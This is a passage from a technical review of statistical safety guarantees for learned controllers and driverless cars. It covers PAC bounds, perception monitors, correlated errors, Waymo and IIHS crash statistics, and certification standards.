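The error probabilities in both papers' models were chosen rather than measured. Measuring them would connect the analysis to statistical evidence. If tests show with confidence 1 − δ that the fault rate is between 15 and 22 percent, an engineer can calculate the risk for the worst rate in that range, and the resulting bound holds with the same confidence.

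### Controllers that use images

A proof about a controller that steers directly from camera images needs a description of the images each state can produce. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, train a second network to generate these images. Its inputs are the vehicle's state, such as its distance from the centre of the lane, and ten numbers that represent variations in lighting, road texture and other surroundings.

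Their guarantee is statistical for starting states and worst-case for images. They draw N starting states at random. For each one, a verification tool tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps, whatever values the ten numbers take. If it succeeds for V of the N states, then with confidence 1 − δ,

P(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

Ma and colleagues treat the two sources of uncertainty differently because engineers can often collect representative starting states, but sampling everything that might change a road's appearance is much harder.

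The bound is computed from 2,000 starting states using Hoeffding's inequality. At δ = 0.001, it therefore cannot exceed 95.6 percent, even if every proof succeeds. The zero-failure rule would give 99.7 percent in that case.

Most of the remaining doubt concerns the image generator. The theorem assumes that for every state and every real scene, some setting of the ten numbers produces an image within a known distance of the real one. No finite set of photographs can confirm this. An engineer could estimate how often the assumption holds for new photographs, but that would add another error rate. That rate would apply to a single photograph, so it would again have to be extended to cover every frame in a run.

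Ma and colleagues tested the method in simulators for aircraft taxiing and lane following, and on a small-scale car in a miniature city. Their training method produced controllers with much higher guaranteed safety than three earlier methods did. The images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, and the generator for the miniature city was fine-tuned on 400 photographs.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest a monitor that needs no image generator. It groups the network's internal responses to past images into boxes, some for images the network got right and others for images it got wrong. The monitor accepts a new answer if the network's response falls in a box of the first kind and rejects it if the response falls in one of the second. Test data then provide one bound on the error rate within each box and another on how often responses to new images fall outside all the boxes. They leave combining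 these bounds to future work.

The bounds are simple to combine if the car brakes whenever the monitor does not accept an answer. Images outside the boxes cause unnecessary braking but do not make the position estimate unsafe, so only the error rate within the good boxes matters for safety. With 1,000 good boxes, an error limit of 1 percent in each and a total δ of 0.001, the engineer needs 1,375 clean samples per box, or almost 1.4 million in total. This bounds the error rate per image, not per run.

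### When the controller changes the images

A camera's error rate depends on how the car moves, which the controller determines. Suppose an engineer tests the camera with a cautious controller that starts braking 40 metres before the sign, and the camera violates its contract on 0.1 percent of runs. The engineer then installs a controller that brakes much later. The car approaches the sign faster, so the images blur more, and the camera violates its contract on 5 percent of runs. The safety proof may be valid for both controllers, but the measured 0.1 percent applies only to the first.

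Small changes in behaviour can compound over a run. Suppose both controllers choose actions at random, and at each step the new one is at most 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. Over 100 steps, a run can become up to 1.1^100, or almost 14,000, times as likely. If the camera fails on such runs, the old test provides no useful limit on how often it will fail under the new controller.

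ScenicProver's combination rule avoids this problem by requiring both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs. Engineers must ensure that evidence from elsewhere meets this requirement. For example, the 99 percent figure for the brakes must be the share of complete runs in traffic during which the brakes work throughout. Tests on a track might instead measure the share of individual brake applications that succeed, and a single run can include many applications.

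The simplest solution is to test the camera with the final controller in the loop. But the engineer then has to repeat the tests whenever the controller changes, which is the recertification that Fulton and colleagues warned about. Contracts avoid this work only if they remain valid under the new controller.

The engineer can make a contract less dependent on the controller by testing each kind of situation separately, as with rain and dry weather. For 20 combinations of distance and speed, a 1 percent limit in each takes 19,720 clean samples in total, at a combined δ of 0.001. The new controller could still change the mix of images within each combination. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the assumptions about the input distribution attached to each probabilistic guarantee when combining it with others. They also mention state-dependent conformal error bounds as a possible basis for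 contracts.

The environment can also react, as when the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car. Even a contract for each distance and speed can then fail, because at the same distance and speed, people may behave differently around the new controller.

### Errors that persist

Correlation between successive errors undermines contracts that tolerate isolated ones. Low sun that hides a stop sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the overall error rate is again one frame in 10,000, but each error has a 50 percent chance of continuing into the next frame. Errors then come in about 1.8 bursts per hour, half of which last at least two frames.

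The contract that allows one error in any three frames now fails in about 59 percent of hours, compared with about 0.1 percent if errors were independent. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so measuring it more precisely would not reveal the problem.

Bursts make the stricter contract, which allows no errors, easier to meet. They concentrate the same number of wrong frames in fewer hours, so the share of error-free hours rises from 2.7 to about 17 percent.

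Model checking can include bursts of errors if the engineer adds a state variable for them, such as whether the sun is in the camera's view. Otherwise, the result can be too optimistic. In Katz and colleagues' model, a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction in one second is no more likely to do so in the next if the advisory stays the same. A confused pilot might continue for several seconds, which the 6.05 percent bound does not account for.

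When engineers do not know how errors are related, they can test the tolerant contract on complete runs. They count a run as a failure if any three consecutive frames contain two errors, and 688 independent runs without a failure again bound the failure rate at 1 percent. The results reflect any correlation between errors within a run. This requires more video than testing separate frames, but it avoids the smaller test's assumption about how those errors are related.

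### Asymptotic guarantees as premises

A safety proof needs a premise about the currently installed component, and an asymptotic guarantee does not provide one unless its rate of convergence is known. Suppose the stop-sign car has a constant but unknown maximum braking force b, and the engineer averages noisy measurements of it. If the errors are independent, come from one distribution and have mean zero, the average converges to b. But the shield needs a lower bound on b that is certain, or almost certain, to hold, and convergence alone does not provide one after any finite number of measurements.

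The asymptotic guarantee becomes a PAC guarantee if the engineer also knows that the standard deviation of the errors is at most σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average of n measurements is wrong by w or more is at most σ²/(nw²). For σ = 0.5 m/s² and w = 0.2 m/s², 6,250 measurements reduce this bound to 0.001. The engineer can then subtract 0.2 m/s² from the average and use the result in the proof, with δ = 0.001.

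Asymptotic guarantees are better suited to performance, where a shield keeps the car safe while the learner improves. But the learning theorems require infinitely many steps, and a shield that relies on a tested camera can fail. If the camera may violate its contract on 1 percent of approaches, the union bound on the probability of any violation reaches 100 percent after 100 approaches. The car's driving may still become excellent in the limit, but the proof no longer shows that the car stays safe while learning.

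An engineer can still guarantee safety for a limited amount of training. To keep the total risk over 10,000 approaches below 1 percent, the camera may violate its contract on at most one approach in a million. Showing this at δ = 0.001 takes about 6.9 million test approaches without a violation. The tests must also remain representative as the learner changes how it drives.

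## Field data and certification practice

Driving on public roads needs no simulator and tests the whole car, including the camera, the brakes and everything else that a safety proof takes as a premise. But serious accidents are rare, so even a dangerous car may drive for a long time before it has one.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to traffic deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet must drive this many miles without a death:

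ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough.

As with other zero-failure tests, a safe fleet can easily fail this one. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive if some deaths occur. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

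*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles, and estimates for larger improvements of 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye. It objects that all these models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for RAND's 5 billion miles, because a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would have about 44 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be fairly accurate.

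In aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, whereas human drivers cause a death about once in 3.7 million hours at an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Showing the aviation rate at 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

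A long record without failures also gives limited assurance about future operation. If someone initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then after n hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is n/(n + s). A system that has run for ten years without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another ten without one. For a 99 percent chance of lasting those ten years, it would need a failure-free record of 990 years.

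### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is nearly RAND's figure, but Waymo's published results do not list fatal crashes separately, so nobody can apply RAND's test to them. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. For other outcomes, it estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows follow from its published differences and percentages.

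| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
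| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but the difference from the 58 expected at the human benchmark rate is too large to be due to chance. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval puts Waymo's rate of such crashes between 85 and 99 percent below it.

Waymo's peer-reviewed research covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) analysed eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the 2025 study found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

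*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Companies then had to report even scrapes that a human driver would ignore. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, 22 percent met or might have met this standard.

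Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions. The rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, although nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had no occupants who could be injured.

Fifty million miles were too few to show whether the rate was above or below the human rate for some types of crash. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, so the pedestrian crash rate could be anywhere from 97 percent below the human rate to 69 percent above it. Three crashes involved cyclists, giving a rate 19 percent above the human one, with an interval from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's later figures show a clear reduction for cyclists, based on more than five times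 as many miles and a different definition of a crash.

There were no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, the expected number is 1.1, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 33 percent chance of having none.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, while IIHS data from Teoh and colleagues give about 1.3. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and the same correction would raise the IIHS figure to 1.9. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this correction brings the two benchmarks within 5 percent of each other. The difference that remains in San Francisco is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the busy streets where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas.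 Waymo's benchmark therefore matches its actual driving more closely. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is 90 percent below its own benchmark and would be 64 percent below the corrected IIHS figure.

Waymo's table shows the smallest improvement for crashes in which its cars are hit from behind, partly because the car in front can do little to prevent them. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. The confidence interval for the 40 percent reduction just includes zero.

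Insurance claims provide another check independent of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to people driving recent car models.

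A net failure rate can leave out safety problems. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* gives negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another as examples. A fleet could have fewer crashes in total and still be more dangerous for cyclists, so the separate figures matter.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. A controller this bad can be identified after very little driving, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles to confirm that a good one rarely kills anyone.

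### Evidence after a software update

A fleet's record usually combines many versions of its software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death while using ten versions for 27.5 million miles each. The zero-failure rule limits only the average of the ten death rates. The newest version's miles alone show only that its death rate is at most ten times the human rate. If the first nine versions were perfect and the tenth was ten times as deadly as human drivers, the fleet would have a 5 percent chance of no deaths, the same as a fleet that always matched human drivers.

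Waymo pools miles from different versions because dividing them would make each comparison less precise. It also says that recent driving carries more weight in the pooled data as the fleet grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so about 37 percent of the miles through June 2026 came from the last six months. At that pace, the fleet could drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, but testing a single version over that distance would mean leaving its known faults unrepaired for the whole period.

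A large fleet can quickly test a new version for more common crashes, although any harm will have happened by the time the results are in. Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have two or three at their past rate. If the whole fleet used the new version, a week of driving would usually be enough to tell whether it still had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without one, or just under four weeks.

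Deaths are too rare for this approach, so evidence about them has to come from earlier versions or other sources. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody would put a car on the road without good reason to think it safe. On this view, the useful question is how much the driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference answers that question without requiring a complete prior distribution. Suppose the engineer is confident with probability θ that the death rate is at most g, and wants to know whether it exceeds a higher limit b. In the worst case, the rate is exactly g with probability θ, and otherwise just above b, where an unsafe car is most likely to keep a clean record. After n miles without a death, the odds that the rate exceeds b are then at most

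((1 − θ)/θ) × e^(−(b − g)n)

Suppose an engineer is 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. About 76 million miles without a death then bring the probability that the car is deadlier than human drivers below 5 percent. If the initial confidence is 50 percent, it takes about 300 million miles. The engineer has to justify that initial confidence with proofs, simulations and component tests, because the driving record does not supply it.

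A similar calculation gives a lower bound on confidence after an update. Suppose the engineer is 95 percent confident that the old version is safer than human drivers, and 99 percent confident that the new one is no worse than the old. By the union bound, the engineer can be at least 94 percent confident that the new version is safer than human drivers. After ten such updates with no further evidence, this lower bound falls to 85 percent. Contracts can help justify the 99 percent figure if tests show that each changed component still satisfies its contract.

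### Assumptions behind published guarantees

Unlike crash rates, which apply to real cars, theorems apply to models of cars. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) call a theorem about a model an "abstract guarantee" and a testable claim about a real system in its surroundings an "operational guarantee". An abstract guarantee becomes an operational one only if its assumptions, such as the braking force in the stop-sign proof, hold for the real system.

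The researchers surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on computer-controlled physical systems. Of these, 43 concerned verification, 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. They excluded papers without a clear guarantee and those that largely repeated work already in the sample. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand and gave each one or more labels.

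| Type of assumption | Share of labels |
| --- | --- |
| How the model represents the system, and how accurate it is | 53.8% |
| Outside conditions, such as other road users, faults and simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical limits, timing and starting states | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but papers that guaranteed safety seldom stated what they assumed about perception, for example that a camera always detects a stop sign. They also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, such as a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Many safety guarantees held only for certain starting states.

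The survey may undercount papers that discuss sensors, because some assumptions about sensors could have been counted under its broad category for models. Li and colleagues also caution that omissions may be due to page limits, and that their sample probably contains too few papers about perception and real deployments. The results do not show what engineers check before they install a system, because the survey covers only what researchers write down.

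The survey included only assumptions that evidence could contradict, so the researchers excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They did not count how many of the assumptions a system could check while operating. Some are easy to check. For example, the car's position estimates become more accurate as it approaches the sign, so it can compare the estimate it made from 40 metres away with one from five metres. It is much harder to check that current traffic matches the calibration data, because a test can detect a difference, but passing the test does not prove that the two are the same.

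Li and colleagues recommend that papers whose assumptions involve randomness state their guarantees in PAC form. They also want papers to state limits on sensor noise and missed detections, and to show how changing those limits affects the guarantee. A manufacturer could then compare these limits with measurements from its own fleet.

### Standards, safety cases and crash reports

Bensalem and colleagues explain that established safety standards mainly address malfunctions. Such standards include IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software. A learned component can cause an accident without malfunctioning, for example if its training data contained no snow-covered stop signs. ISO 21448 covers such cases, where the danger comes from limited performance or an incomplete specification. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues judged that guidelines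 and standards for learned components offered only high-level principles and left concrete methods open to interpretation.

IEC 61508 defines the probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Bensalem and colleagues show that this probability equals a classifier's error rate when each input is weighted by how often it occurs in operation. A PAC upper bound on the error rate is therefore also an upper bound on this failure probability, as long as the samples reflect real use.

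A 2020 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean examined how well neural networks generalize beyond their training data, as part of the evidence for certifying them. Generalization bounds cannot come close to aviation's target for a whole aircraft. For a failure rate of one in a billion at δ = 0.001, the bound based on the number of candidate controllers requires about 22 trillion training runs without a failure, even for a network with 1,000 weights. Testing the trained controller on separate runs requires 6.9 billion without a failure. A generalization bound is more realistic for a single component with a modest error limit, if a monitor or a second sensor catches most of its errors.

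Safety standards are also poorly suited to frequent retraining. Bensalem and colleagues point out that developers improve learned components repeatedly, and that each round may change both the data and the intended operating conditions.

Waymo decides whether to release new software using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company sets acceptance criteria for possible hazards and tests each new version against them. After release, it uses crash statistics to check whether this process works.

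Simulations supply some of the evidence about deaths that road mileage cannot. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

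Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how far those vehicles drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this prevents anyone from calculating crash rates for companies that keep their mileage private. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, that a person would or might have reported to the police, but they had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

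*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. However, this comparison does not measure how often crashes occur, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds closer to those for human drivers, which should reduce the number of trivial crashes that researchers have to sort out by hand. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report their mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation. If companies also reported mileage for each software version, regulators could check whether an update had raised the rate of the more common crashes.
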